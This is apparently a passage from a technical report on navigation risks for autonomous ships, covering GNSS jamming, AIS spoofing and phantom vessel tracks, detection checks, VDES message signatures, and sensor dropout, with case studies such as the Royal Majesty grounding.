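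Nearly all of this evidence comes from aircraft, and it is a poor guide to what happened on ships. Radio signals at these frequencies travel more or less in a straight line, so their reach depends on height. Raymaker and colleagues use this formula for the greatest distance in kilometres:

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of transmitter and receiver in metres. A jammer 30 metres up a warship's mast could reach an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 435 kilometres away, if it were powerful enough. It could reach another ship's antenna, also at 30 metres, from only about 45 kilometres. A jammer that disturbs 140 aircraft may therefore affect few ships, and those few receive a much stronger signal because they are so close.

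### What insurers have to prove

Insurers' public statements deal mainly with general risk and cover, not with the cause of either 2025 accident. Ordinary hull policies cover collisions and groundings, but *Marine Risks Rise as GPS Jamming Spreads* (Business Insurance, 2025) reports that insurers increasingly invoke clauses that exclude cyberattacks.

Such an exclusion can add a fourth question, about intent. In HFW's analysis, the insurer has to show that someone used the jamming or spoofing as a "means of inflicting harm", which is difficult when nobody can identify the person responsible. An association of average adjusters, the specialists who apportion marine losses, takes a similar view. According to Browne Jacobson, another law firm, the association warned insurers that spoofing alone does not trigger an exclusion, and that questions of causation, crew conduct and who carried out the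 attack are now entangled in the same claims.

The exclusion might therefore not apply to an accident caused by interference. If one of the ships off Long Beach had run aground, the interference would probably have come from a scheduled government test with no hostile purpose. It is harder to say whether the exclusion would apply to an accident caused by signals meant to confuse drones near Gaza, because the sender intended harm, but not to the ships.

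DNK, which insures Norwegian ships against war risks, gives a discount to customers who supplement GPS with a positioning service from the Iridium communications satellites. As of September 2026, RNTF knew of no other insurer that had done anything comparable.

### What the crews did

None of the ships in these cases was autonomous, and no documented accident from 2017 to 2026 involves interference with an autonomous ship. The lack of accidents is little evidence of how well such ships would cope, because the four Japanese ships have been in commercial service for a year at most and none of the 31 hotspots lies on their routes.

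The cases show some of the crews' work that software would have to take over. Off Long Beach, the crews noticed that something was wrong, described it to the traffic service, and continued through busy lanes in good visibility. Because seven ships called, the people ashore knew that the fault was not in one receiver. An autonomous ship would need some way to make and receive such reports.

On Australia's Great Barrier Reef, a faulty GPS unit caused every display on the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* to show the wrong position for the ship. gCaptain reports that the pilot noticed a sector light, a navigation light whose colour shows the direction from which a ship is approaching, and turned away from the reef. Software could do the same only if it could recognise the light on camera and had a rule to trust it over the chart. People can also disregard signs of danger. The Australian Transport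 Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* records that a traffic operator ashore saw an unusual grounding alert for the ship and dismissed it as an error.

On the *Marco Polo*, the correct information was available throughout. The second GPS receiver worked, the radar picture was unaffected, and one radar labelled its position "Dead Reckoned". The ship's AIS was still broadcasting her true position. When the master called the rescue centre an hour after the second grounding, he said that the ship was drifting in water 30 metres deep. The operator saw from the AIS track that she was stationary on a shoal, and later asked him to check a paper chart. He realised only then that the electronic chart was wrong.

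A program could have made several of these comparisons at 02:00, when the crew were changing watch. It would also have had to detect the grounding. The speed fell from 17 knots to 9 with no change in engine settings, the hull shook, and tank alarms soon followed. A controller that relied on the chart and tried to restore its planned speed would have continued towards the second shoal, as the crew did.

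## False, missing and invented ships in AIS data

AIS data are often useful, as on the *Marco Polo*, where they correctly contradicted the chart. But a receiver cannot verify a message from its contents alone. An autonomous ship that plans its manoeuvres around other ships' reports may try to avoid a ship that is somewhere else, or fail to detect one nearby.

### What a message contains

The standard AIS position report is 168 bits long. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a study that searches AIS data for GNSS spoofing, describes the report's main fields. A second message adds details such as the ship's name. Sensors supply some of the data, and people type in the rest.

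| Content | Where it comes from | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Identity number | Typed in at installation | Two ships with the same number |
| Navigational status, such as "at anchor" | Set by an officer | A ship "at anchor" at 15 knots |
| Position, speed and course over the ground | GNSS receiver | A false fix |
| Heading | Gyrocompass | A constant offset |
| Time stamp | GNSS clock | A wrong second |
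| Name, type and dimensions | Typed in at installation | A hull drawn in the wrong place |
| Destination and draught | Typed in for each voyage | The last voyage's port |

*SeaSpoofFinder* points out that the AIS time stamp gives only the second within the minute, from 0 to 59. Receiving software has to take the hour and minute from its own clock, so a report that arrives exactly a minute late looks new. The values 60 to 63 have special meanings, such as that the sending ship is using dead reckoning or that its positioning system is out of order. These values are a useful warning, but they appear only if the sending ship's equipment has detected the fault.

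### How ships share the channel

AIS runs on two radio channels near 162 megahertz. The protocol divides every minute on each channel into 2,250 slots, according to *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* (2025), and each 27-millisecond slot holds one position report. On the open sea, transmitters choose their own slots without a central station. Each one listens for free slots, takes what it needs and announces which it will use next, so that other ships avoid them.

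A ship sends its position every 2 seconds to 3 minutes, depending on its speed and whether it is turning, and its name and dimensions every 6 minutes. The two AIS channels together have room for 750 ships if each reports every ten seconds, but only 150 if each reports every two seconds. When free time slots run out, transmitters begin to reuse the slots of distant ships, and a receiver between the two ships may lose both messages. A few missing reports in a crowded strait are therefore normal and don't mean that anything is wrong with the ship.

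### Why a receiver cannot verify the sender

An AIS message identifies its sender only by a nine-digit number, the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), and contains nothing to prove that the number is right. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) notes that any AIS transmitter can send a well-formed report under any MMSI. An ordinary receiver puts a symbol on the display at whatever coordinates the message contains, without measuring where the signal came from.

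IALA, the international organisation for lighthouses, buoys and other aids to navigation, explains that the security of maritime radio used to depend on few people having the equipment to misuse it. Cheap programmable radios have ended that protection, and the message format has not changed.

### Which ships must carry AIS

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires AIS on three groups of ships, which IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) restates in its latest amendments:

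- ships of 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more on international voyages
- cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on domestic voyages
- passenger ships of any size

These ships must keep AIS on at all times, except where international agreements or rules protect navigational information. IMO's guidelines also let a master switch it off if leaving it on would endanger the ship, for example where pirates or missiles are a threat.

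Most fishing boats and yachts fall below these limits, although some governments set stricter ones. The European Union requires AIS on fishing boats longer than 15 metres. Many small craft voluntarily carry a simpler set that transmits at lower power and often only every 30 seconds. Navies do not have to use AIS, although the US Navy began to use it more in busy waters after two collisions in 2017, according to the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*. Many of the vessels that an autonomous ship meets may therefore be legally missing from AIS.

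### Five failures and what they look like nearby

What an autonomous ship observes depends on whether it is near the other ship's true position or near the reported one.

| Failure | Cause | Near the true position | Near the reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ship with a false fix | Jamming, GNSS spoofing or a receiver fault | Radar echo without an AIS symbol | AIS symbol without an echo |
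| Falsified own position | The operator wants to hide where the ship is | Radar echo without an AIS symbol | AIS symbol without an echo |
| AIS switched off | Secrecy, fear of attack or a fault | Radar echo without an AIS symbol | No reported position |
| Phantom ship or false mark | Somebody else's false message, or false data added ashore | No ship there | AIS symbol without an echo |
| Innocent error | Wrong settings, shared identity numbers, old data | Symbol of the wrong size, or one that jumps away | Symbol that appears and vanishes |

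The five causes produce much the same few patterns in AIS data, and software on a passing ship will often be unable to tell them apart. Comparing a ship with the surrounding traffic can help to some extent, because GNSS interference usually shifts the reported positions of many ships at once. Raymaker and colleagues therefore labelled ships with solitary anomalies "self-spoofed or faulty".

Interference can also reach the autonomous ship itself. If counterfeit signals give every receiver in the area the same false position, two ships 5 miles apart will both report being at that point. Software that subtracts one position from the other will get a distance of zero, as if the ships had already collided. If the signals instead shift both positions by the same distance in the same direction, the errors cancel and the calculated distance is correct, although both ships appear in the wrong place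 on the chart.

### Innocent errors

Some transmitters report offset or mirrored coordinates for months. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, told Euronews (2021) that such errors are very easy to spot because the ships appear to be in the Himalayas or over Antarctica.

When two ships share an MMSI, software that sorts messages by this identity number joins their positions into one track, which appears to leap back and forth between them although both ships are moving normally. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) removes such cases before it looks for interference. It searches for one number in use at the same time in two places too far apart for a single ship. It also removes old reports that a station has resent, which would make a ship appear to return to an earlier position.

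Wrong dimensions cause smaller errors, but these may be more dangerous at close quarters. AIS gives a ship's size as the distances from its GNSS antenna to the bow, the stern and the two sides. On a 300-metre ship with the antenna 50 metres from the stern, the bow is 250 metres ahead of the reported position. If the installer swapped the bow and stern distances, software would place the bow only 50 metres ahead. A planner that calculated a crossing 500 metres in front of the bow would really leave 300 metres. SOLAS requires an annual test of each AIS set, including its programmed details, but an error can persist until the next test.

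### The phantom warships of 2020 and 2021

On 4 and 5 February 2021, AIS data showed nine Swedish naval vessels apparently on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona. The Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bergman then studied the messages for Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that monitors activity at sea, and its partner SkyTruth. Global Fishing Watch published his account as *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*.

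Although the false reports looked genuine at first sight, Bergman found a pattern in their technical data that the vessels' real AIS broadcasts lacked. Ships' displays never show these data. He searched a global archive for the pattern and found suspected false tracks for nearly 100 vessels, almost all of them warships, between August 2020 and July 2021.

He could confirm 15 of these, from seven countries, with satellite images taken while the false track was running. In every case, there was no ship at the reported position. Images taken when the same vessels were broadcasting normally showed them at their AIS positions. One false track showed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and five other large warships sailing together off Ireland, where the satellite image showed none of them. Another showed an American survey ship entering the Baltic four days before its real transmitter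 reported a position off Virginia.

The case that attracted the most attention involved the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen*. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed both ships leaving Odesa and sailing to the naval base at Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, but witnesses and a live webcam confirmed that they were at the quay in Odesa. Four days later, *Defender* did sail through the disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia said its forces fired warning shots. Global Fishing Watch warns that if the destroyer had not been broadcasting her own position, a false track could have shown her closer to the shore or manoeuvring aggressively.

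It is not known who made the tracks. *UK Warship victim of Russian Cyberattack* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2021) blames Russia in its headline and says that both GPS and AIS spoofing were involved. However, the remark it quotes from the laboratory's Todd Humphreys supports only the claim that a false AIS signal in *Defender*'s name is easy to produce. The pattern Bergman described suggests simulated messages, which can be produced without interfering with a ship's GPS. Suspected false tracks also put two Russian warships in Ukrainian and Polish waters, which makes the motive less clear.

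It is also unclear whether anyone sent these messages by radio. Only shore stations reported them, not satellites. A receiver in Gdynia reported one ship supposedly near Kiel, which is more than 300 miles away and far out of range. Somebody may have fed the data directly into the networks that collect shore station reports. Organisers of simulated yacht races had already done something similar, and public tracking sites showed their imaginary boats in the middle of the Atlantic. However, receivers close to the supposed ships reported other false warship positions, so this may not explain every case.

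If the false data entered the AIS feed ashore, no ship nearby received them. That would explain why Global Fishing Watch says they did not directly compromise collision avoidance. An autonomous ship with its own antenna would have been unaffected, but a remote operator watching the same waters through an internet service would have seen a warship that wasn't there.

### Tankers that report false positions

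In late February 2023, four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away, according to another analysis by Global Fishing Watch. A recent Western price cap on Russian oil had given some operators a reason to hide where their ships were loading. Many of the older tankers in this trade lack the usual inspections and insurance.

A ship near one of these tankers can detect the false position. AIS has a range of at most about 40 nautical miles between ships, so a message that reports a position 300 miles away must have come from a much closer transmitter. Unusual weather can extend radio range, but not for days on end. The check shows that an unseen ship is within range, but not where it is.

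The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is harder to interpret because GNSS interference has become common in the same waters. Raymaker and colleagues' data from the winter of 2024–25 contain many solitary anomalies, but a faulty transmitter can produce anomalies that look like deliberate falsification. The wartime AIS spoofing cases in the Gulf that HFW cited may include both tankers whose operators were hiding their positions and ships that unintentionally transmitted false fixes. Neither source provides a reliable count of operators who falsified their own positions.

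### Ships that go dark near Hormuz

A ship "goes dark" when it switches off its AIS. Masters near the Strait of Hormuz had good reason to do so in 2026, since AIS gives attackers the same information it gives friendly ships. IMO reported that by 21 May attacks had struck 38 merchant ships and that more than 1,500 vessels were stranded in the region.

It is hard to tell from AIS data how many ships went dark there. A ship whose GNSS receiver is jammed has no valid position to send and can vanish from a tracking map with its AIS still on. Messages also get lost where hundreds of ships are waiting close together. Whatever the reason, the missing ship is still on the water, and an autonomous ship that relied on AIS would have no name, course or speed for it.

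### False navigation marks

AIS also transmits navigation marks. Some are virtual and appear on ships' displays with no buoy in the water. Authorities can place one over a new wreck within minutes. Because even a genuine virtual mark has no radar echo, a missing echo is not evidence that the mark is false.

*Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) describes a trial near Felixstowe in September 2024, in which the General Lighthouse Authorities tested how a false message could affect such a mark. The researchers broadcast a virtual north cardinal mark, which means that safe water lies to its north. They then sent a second message with the same name, identity number and position, but changed the mark to a south cardinal. The AIS set and the electronic chart on the *Alert*, one of the authorities' ships, both immediately replaced the correct mark with the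 false one.

A ship that obeyed the false mark would pass it on the dangerous side. An autonomous ship might do so if its software treated charted marks as fixed limits on where it may go. The trial involved one mark and one ship's equipment, but the researchers say the equipment on all ships today has the same weakness.

### What checks on AIS data can find

Analysts look for false reports by checking the messages against the protocol, against the way ships move and against past traffic.

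Protocol checks compare the slot in which a message arrives with the one its sender announced. A mismatch suggests that a second transmitter is using the same identity, but a genuine ship with a wrong GNSS clock can also fail this test. Arrival times give only a rough indication of distance. One bit of an AIS message lasts 104 microseconds, during which a radio signal travels 31 kilometres, so a receiver that timed messages to the nearest bit could not tell a ship at 5 kilometres from one at 30. Several shore stations with accurate clocks can do much better by comparing their measurements. IALA's *VDES VHF Data Link (VDL) Integrity Monitoring* (2025) gives shore authorities guidance on determining whether someone is injecting errors into the radio link.

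Motion checks are simple tests for impossible speeds, jumps and positions on land. In Raymaker and colleagues' data, a program that flagged a ship after a single report more than 5 kilometres from the position the software predicted would have flagged 36.1 percent of vessels. The study's stricter rules, which require the problem to persist, flagged only 0.7 percent.

| Check | Measured result | What nobody has measured |
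|---|---|---|
| One report over 5 km from its prediction | 36.1% of vessels affected at least once | How many of these reports were deliberately false |
| Abnormal reports for most of 30 minutes | Under 0.1% of vessels flagged in the median port without known spoofing; no port above 1% | How many false tracks it misses |
| Bergman's message pattern | No ship present in any of the 15 cases checked against images | How many false tracks lack the pattern |

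The low error rate of the 30-minute rule is of limited use at sea because an encounter could be over before the alarm. Two ships approaching each other at 15 knots each would close a gap of 15 nautical miles in half an hour. The 15 correct results for Bergman's pattern are encouraging, but even if they were a random sample, they would be compatible with up to 18 percent of the flagged tracks being genuine.

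Learned anomaly detectors use a neural network or another statistical model to learn from past traffic how ships usually move through an area, then score how likely each new track is. They can pick out a cargo ship slowly circling outside the shipping lane, even though it breaks no speed limit. But an unusual track need not be false, since fishing boats, rescue vessels and ships avoiding a collision all behave unusually.

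Researchers need tracks known to be false to measure such a detector's error rate, and these are scarce. They can use artificial examples instead, but good results on these may not predict how well the detector handles real cases. Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if false ships are rare. In an invented example, 10 tracks in 10,000 are false, and the detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine ones. About 100 of its roughly 109 alarms are then mistakes.

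### Why a plausible phantom passes

A phantom that appears to travel along a shipping lane at 12 knots moves 62 metres between reports ten seconds apart, as a real ship would. Its reports describe a smooth track, so the motion check finds almost no difference from the predicted positions. The reported positions are in the water and within radio range. The duplicate check finds nothing if no other ship in the area uses the same MMSI, and the timing check finds nothing if the messages arrive in the slots they announce. A learned detector gives the track a good score because it resembles the traffic in the training data, and the score improves as the detector learns normal traffic better.

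All these checks compare messages with other messages, or with what ships generally do, so software needs another sensor, such as radar, to find out that there is no ship at the reported position.

The phantom warships were discovered because the Swedish navy knew where its ships were. The pattern Bergman found resulted from how somebody had generated those messages, and a different method might leave a different pattern or none.

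A receiver can also examine the radio signal itself. Every transmitter has slight imperfections that shape its signal, and a shore station can use earlier transmissions to recognise them. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* distinguishes two tasks. To detect an unknown transmitter, the station checks whether the signal matches any ship on record. To detect a known ship that is using another known ship's identification number, it has to compare the signal with that of the ship that normally uses the number, because the transmitter itself is already on record. The method suits a port with regular visitors better than an autonomous ship on a long voyage, which would constantly meet legitimate ships whose signals it had never received.

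### What the VHF Data Exchange System adds

The VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) adds faster radio channels to AIS, including a link to satellites. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee accepted it as an alternative to AIS on 21 May 2026. Its main benefit against false messages is that it has room for digital signatures.

The sender computes a signature from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key sent the message and that nobody has changed it. In the Felixstowe trial, the signature was 512 bits long, three times the length of a position report. Sending it over the AIS channels would have added a lot of traffic, so the researchers used one of the new VDES channels. The signature also covered the full time of transmission, so nobody could record a genuine message and later pass it off as new.

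While the *Alert*'s own equipment accepted the false south cardinal mark, a second receiver on board checked the signatures. It marked the genuine message as verified and kept the correct symbol on its chart. Ordinary AIS sets could still read the signed message because the AIS message itself had not changed, but they couldn't check its signature.

Digital signatures take up radio capacity, which is limited in busy ports. *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* proposes ordinary signatures where traffic is light and a method called TESLA for messages from shore stations in crowded areas. With TESLA, the station attaches a short code to each message and releases the key a little later. A receiver has to wait for the key before it can trust the message, and it needs a roughly correct clock to confirm that the message arrived before the key became public. Most ships set their clocks by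 GNSS, so a false satellite signal could interfere with this check too.

A valid signature confirms who sent a message but not that the position in it is true, so signatures have limited value against most of the five failures.

| Failure | Effect of signatures |
|---|---|
| Honest ship with a false fix | None: the ship signs a wrong position in good faith |
| Falsified own position | The ship can sign its own false report, but can no longer pass as another ship |
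| AIS switched off | None |
| Phantom ship or false mark | Strong, if the receiver expects a signature and rejects messages without one |
| Innocent error | Separates ships that share a number; does not correct wrong dimensions |

Even for phantom ships, the benefit of signed reports depends on how many real ships sign theirs. As long as most don't, an autonomous ship that ignores all unsigned reports will also ignore real traffic. Navigation marks are a better place to start signing, because a small number of known authorities broadcast their reports.

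Under IMO's performance standard, VDES equipment should be able to verify signatures and authenticate AIS messages, but the amended SOLAS rule does not require ships to sign their messages. Signing also requires someone to issue the keys and withdraw stolen ones. IALA has a guideline for a register of maritime identities that could do this, and the Felixstowe researchers used keys generated with its software. When they wrote up the trial, IALA's separate guideline on authentication was still awaiting approval.

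The SOLAS amendment takes effect on 1 January 2028, unless enough governments object before 1 July 2027. Ships may then carry either AIS or VDES, so owners can keep their existing AIS sets. Ships with VDES must still send ordinary AIS messages, because IMO does not accept the new channels as a substitute. Receivers will therefore continue to get unsigned AIS reports long after 2028.

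## When a sensor stops or degrades without warning

A ship that cannot trust AIS must rely on its own radar, cameras, compass and speed log. These can fail without outside interference, and the failure may not be obvious. Sensor dropout is any loss of a sensor's data, including losses that trigger an alarm and losses hidden by old or estimated values.

### Five kinds of dropout

| Kind | What the software receives | Example | Main clue |
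|---|---|---|---|
| Announced loss | Nothing, or values marked invalid | A radar cable breaks and the echoes end | The alarm |
| Frozen values | The last good value, over and over | A camera's computer hangs and keeps sending one picture | Nothing changes while the ship moves |
| Late values | Correct values from an earlier moment | A busy network delays the heading by two seconds | The time stamp, if the sensor itself sets it |
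| Estimates | Calculated values in place of measurements | A GNSS receiver continues by dead reckoning | A status mark in the message, if any program reads it |
| Partial loss | Some of the data, or all of it in poorer quality | Salt dries on a third of a lens | Often none |

Late data can cause position errors even when every sensor measures correctly. If a ship is turning at one degree a second and its heading arrives two seconds late, the software misaligns the radar picture on the chart by two degrees. An echo 3 nautical miles away then appears about 190 metres from its true position.

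A common safeguard is to treat late sensor data as lost. *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a driverless racing car that gives each sensor a flag, which is 1 while the signal is valid and up to date and 0 after a dropout or timeout. The car makes an emergency stop if it loses its inertial unit, its wheel speeds, or both GNSS and lidar positioning. If it loses only a separate velocity sensor, it continues in a degraded mode. Ships could use the same flags, but a large ship may need a mile or more to stop, and it then drifts. The flags also stay at 1 if a device sends an old image with a new time stamp, or an estimate marked as valid.

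### Causes and alarms

The table's causes of degradation for AIS, radar, cameras and lidar come mainly from *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, a survey by Liu, Song and colleagues (2026). The other entries reflect ordinary marine practice, and individual sensor models differ.

| Sensor | What stops it | What degrades it | Usual alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS receiver | Broken antenna cable; jamming | Few satellites in view; reflections | Loss of position |
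| AIS | Failed antenna or power supply | Radio interference; a crowded channel | Equipment fault; "lost target" when a tracked ship stops reporting |
| Radar | Failed transmitter or scanner motor | Sea and rain clutter; other radars on the same frequency; masts that block the view | Missing echo, rotation or heading signal; "lost target"; none for a blind sector |
| Visible-light camera | Power or network failure | Darkness, fog, rain, snow, glare, salt | Loss of picture |
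| Thermal camera | Power or network failure | Hot background; heavy rain | Loss of picture |
| Lidar | Power or network failure | Rain, snow, fog, strong light, reflections from the water | Loss of data; none when the points merely thin out |
| Gyrocompass | Power failure | Hours of settling after a restart; wrong corrections | Power or system fault; disagreement with a second compass, where the ship has one |
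| Speed log | Failed sensor under the hull | Marine growth; air bubbles | Loss of signal |
| Inertial sensors | Electronic fault | Slow drift | Failed self-test; none for drift |

Heavy rain affects X-band radar, the common type with a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, but fog hardly does, so the survey's claim that this radar fails in poor visibility is overstated. S-band radar has longer waves, which get through rain better.

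Most of these alarms monitor the equipment, while partial loss usually happens between the equipment and the target. A formula in the survey for adding artificial haze to clear pictures explains why a camera in fog raises no alarm:

g = f·t + A(1 − t)

Here g is the brightness of a point in the hazy picture, f is its brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through. Suppose a black hull has a brightness of 0.1 in clear air and the white deckhouse above it has 0.9. If t is 0.1, the difference between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.08. The camera still delivers 30 pictures a second, and every point in them still has a valid brightness.

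### The *Royal Majesty*, 1995

On 9 June 1995, the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The following night it ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

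About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The signal returned briefly, then failed for good at 13:11. The cable ran across an area where people sometimes walked, and someone may have tripped over it, but investigators could not establish this. According to the NTSB, the ship owner's staff later found that the cable's shield wire had separated at the antenna.

The receiver changed to dead reckoning, as its designers had intended. It calculated positions from the gyrocompass and the speed log and sent them on in the usual format. It gave four signs of the change:

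- a series of chirps that lasted one second in all
- the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about 9 centimetres wide
- status bits in its messages that changed from "valid" to "invalid"
- a closed switch to which an installer could have connected an external alarm, but nobody had

The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The autopilot did not read the status bits. Its manufacturer, STN Atlas, expected any device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send only satellite positions, and to leave the position blank or stop transmitting when it had none. Nobody had told the company that this receiver would switch to dead reckoning. The NTSB faulted the receiver for not identifying itself as a combined instrument and reporting its mode. However, the full investigation report acknowledges that the industry standard's message for reporting the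 mode had no code for dead reckoning.

As a further safeguard, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and would sound a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now dead reckoning too, using the same compass and log, so the two positions agreed while the wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest. An error of 17 miles in 33 hours is a drift of only half a knot. The alarm had usually sounded during earlier, brief GPS interruptions, so the officers probably took its silence as a sign that GPS was working.

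An independent receiver on the bridge used Loran-C, the forerunner of eLoran, and showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and could not compare the two. The echo sounder's alarm was set to zero, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual 3 metres. At 3 metres it might have sounded 40 minutes before the grounding.

One check appeared to confirm the false position. The chief officer was expecting the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time, bearing and distance. The target was probably a different buoy about 15 miles away, which marked a wreck. He could not identify it by eye in the glare of the setting sun, but he reported that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. Software that compares radar echoes with the chart could make the same mistake if it looked for a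 match only near the position it already had.

The next officer on watch did not find the second buoy but told the master that he had seen it. He took no action when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's poor training, the design of the bridge system and this officer's failure to act.

On the *Marco Polo*, 28 years after the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, the crew followed a dead-reckoned position onto a shoal even though the alarms repeated for ten minutes. The *Royal Majesty*'s alarm lasted one second. A program could have read the status bits in every message, but only if its programmers had known that a message marked "invalid" could still contain a complete and plausible position.

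### Carrying another ship through a gap

Tracking software also uses dead reckoning, for other ships. If a target disappears behind rain clutter, the software moves it on from its last position at its last known speed and course. The uncertainty of the predicted position grows with time:

σ(t) = √(σp² + σv²t²)

σp is the uncertainty of the last position, σv that of the velocity, and t the time since the last detection. The squares add because the formula treats the two errors as independent. With σp = 30 metres and σv = 0.5 metres a second, the uncertainty is about 42 metres after one minute and 153 metres after five. After five minutes, nearly all of it comes from the velocity.

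The formula covers errors in the velocity measured before the gap, but not changes in velocity during the gap. The next table compares the calculated uncertainty with the error for a ship at 12 knots that turns 30 degrees just after it disappears. A real ship turns gradually, so its error would be somewhat smaller.

| Time since last detection | Calculated uncertainty | Error caused by a 30-degree turn |
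|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 42 m | 192 m |
| 2 minutes | 67 m | 383 m |
| 5 minutes | 153 m | 959 m |

Such a turn is most likely when there is a risk of collision, because the collision regulations then require a ship to alter course.

Tracking software can allow for turns by adding random accelerations to its prediction. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection* (2026) does this for a small inflatable boat, with a typical acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, redrawn every 0.2 seconds. After a minute without a detection, these accelerations alone would spread the possible positions by about 360 metres. That may suit a fast boat, but it is far too much for a tanker. A wide spread also makes the software more likely to attach the track to a wave or another ship.

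The software eventually has to delete the track, which it may do after a set number of missed detections or when the uncertainty exceeds a limit. An international standard requires ships' radars to keep tracking a target that is clearly visible in five of ten consecutive scans. Ten scans take about 25 seconds at a typical rotation speed. If the software deletes a track too early, a ship that is still there disappears from the picture, but if it keeps the track too long, the picture shows a ship where there may be none, and the real ship may reappear elsewhere as a new target.

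Liu and colleagues simulated short losses of AIS or radar in NavEYE, the system that combines AIS, radar and camera data by fixed formulas. They compared switching immediately to the remaining sensor with their method of gradually blending the old track with the new one.

| Lost source | Method | Jump at the switch | Average deviation during the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | Immediate switch | 210 m | 144 m |
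| AIS | Gradual blending | 23 m | 38 m |
| Radar | Immediate switch | 62 m | 33 m |
| Radar | Gradual blending | 22 m | 6 m |

Losing AIS had a worse effect because the radar positions were much less accurate. However, the test conditions favoured the method. The reference ship was a ferry on a fixed route with regular movements, which suits straight-line prediction. The old track's weight probably fades within seconds, so such a large improvement in the average suggests that the gaps were very short. The prediction also relies on only two earlier points. If they are one second apart and their errors differ by 2 metres, the estimated speed is wrong by 2 metres a second, and the predicted position is off by 120 metres after a minute.

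### Choosing the sensor from moment to moment

Software can also switch sensors as conditions change. The study of the inflatable boat tried this from the shore at Ayia Napa in Cyprus, using a fixed camera and a lidar with a range of 130 metres. A GNSS receiver on the boat gave its true position.

The software, a particle filter, keeps 1,000 guesses of the boat's position and velocity and weights each by how well it fits the measurements. The entropy of the weights, H = −Σ w·log₂w, is high when many guesses are about equally likely and low when a few are much more likely than the rest. Every 0.2 seconds, the adaptive version calculates how much a measurement from each sensor is expected to reduce the entropy, and uses the sensor with the larger expected reduction.

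The table gives the average position error and, in brackets, the share of time the track was lost. A track counted as lost after it had been more than 50 metres from the true position for a full second. This test can't be used on a real ship, where the target's true position is unknown.

| Sensors used | Within 325 m of the marina | 325–650 m | Beyond 650 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 4.7 m (0%) | 1.9 m (79%) | No usable track (100%) |
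| Camera only | 19.5 m (7%) | 22.4 m (28%) | 19.6 m (31%) |
| Both together | 16.4 m (4%) | 22.4 m (28%) | 19.6 m (31%) |
| Adaptive choice | 5.6 m (0%) | 22.2 m (28%) | 19.6 m (31%) |

Near the marina, the camera and lidar together did much worse than lidar alone because the software gave too much weight to the less accurate camera. The lidar's figure of 1.9 metres in the middle zone is misleading because it covers only the short periods when the lidar still held the track.

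The adaptive choice came close to the best single sensor at close range and matched the camera farther out. But the method does not measure how well a sensor is working. For each sensor, the software generates a hypothetical measurement at the predicted position and assumes that sensor's normal accuracy, so salt on the lens would not change the camera's score as long as pictures kept arriving. The researchers warn that relying on one sensor at a time reduces redundancy and suggest returning to several when uncertainty rises. Their evidence comes from a single recorded trip, which they processed 200 times with different random numbers.

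### What a learned network does with a missing input

A neural network that combines sensors normally needs input from all of them. When one fails, the software has to fill in the missing data, and the simplest substitute is zeros. For a camera, zeros make a black picture. A network trained only on images from working cameras cannot distinguish a missing picture from a dark, empty sea.

A much simplified detector illustrates the problem. It multiplies the camera's evidence for a ship by 0.6 and the radar's by 0.4, adds the two and reports a ship if the sum exceeds 0.5. If each sensor's evidence is 0.9, the sum is also 0.9. If the camera fails and its evidence drops to zero, the sum falls to 0.36 and the detector no longer reports the ship, even though the radar's evidence is still 0.9. Dividing the sum by the radar's weight of 0.4 would restore the 0.9, but only if the software had detected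 the camera's failure. There is no such simple correction for a real network, which has millions of weights.

Developers can instead remove inputs at random during training, so that the network learns to work without them. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (2026), a study of radio links, gives each training example a probability p of having one randomly chosen sensor's data replaced with zeros. With three sensors and p = 0.3, each sensor would be missing from 10 percent of the examples. A second version also trains with partly degraded inputs, such as noisy images.

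*MambaFusion* (2026) reports results from this kind of training in cars, with a removal probability of 0.15. The network kept 85 percent of its average precision without cameras and 67 percent without lidar. Average precision reflects both missed objects and false detections. The paper concludes that the system preserves "essential safety margins", but it is hard to judge safety from a loss of a third without knowing which objects the network missed.

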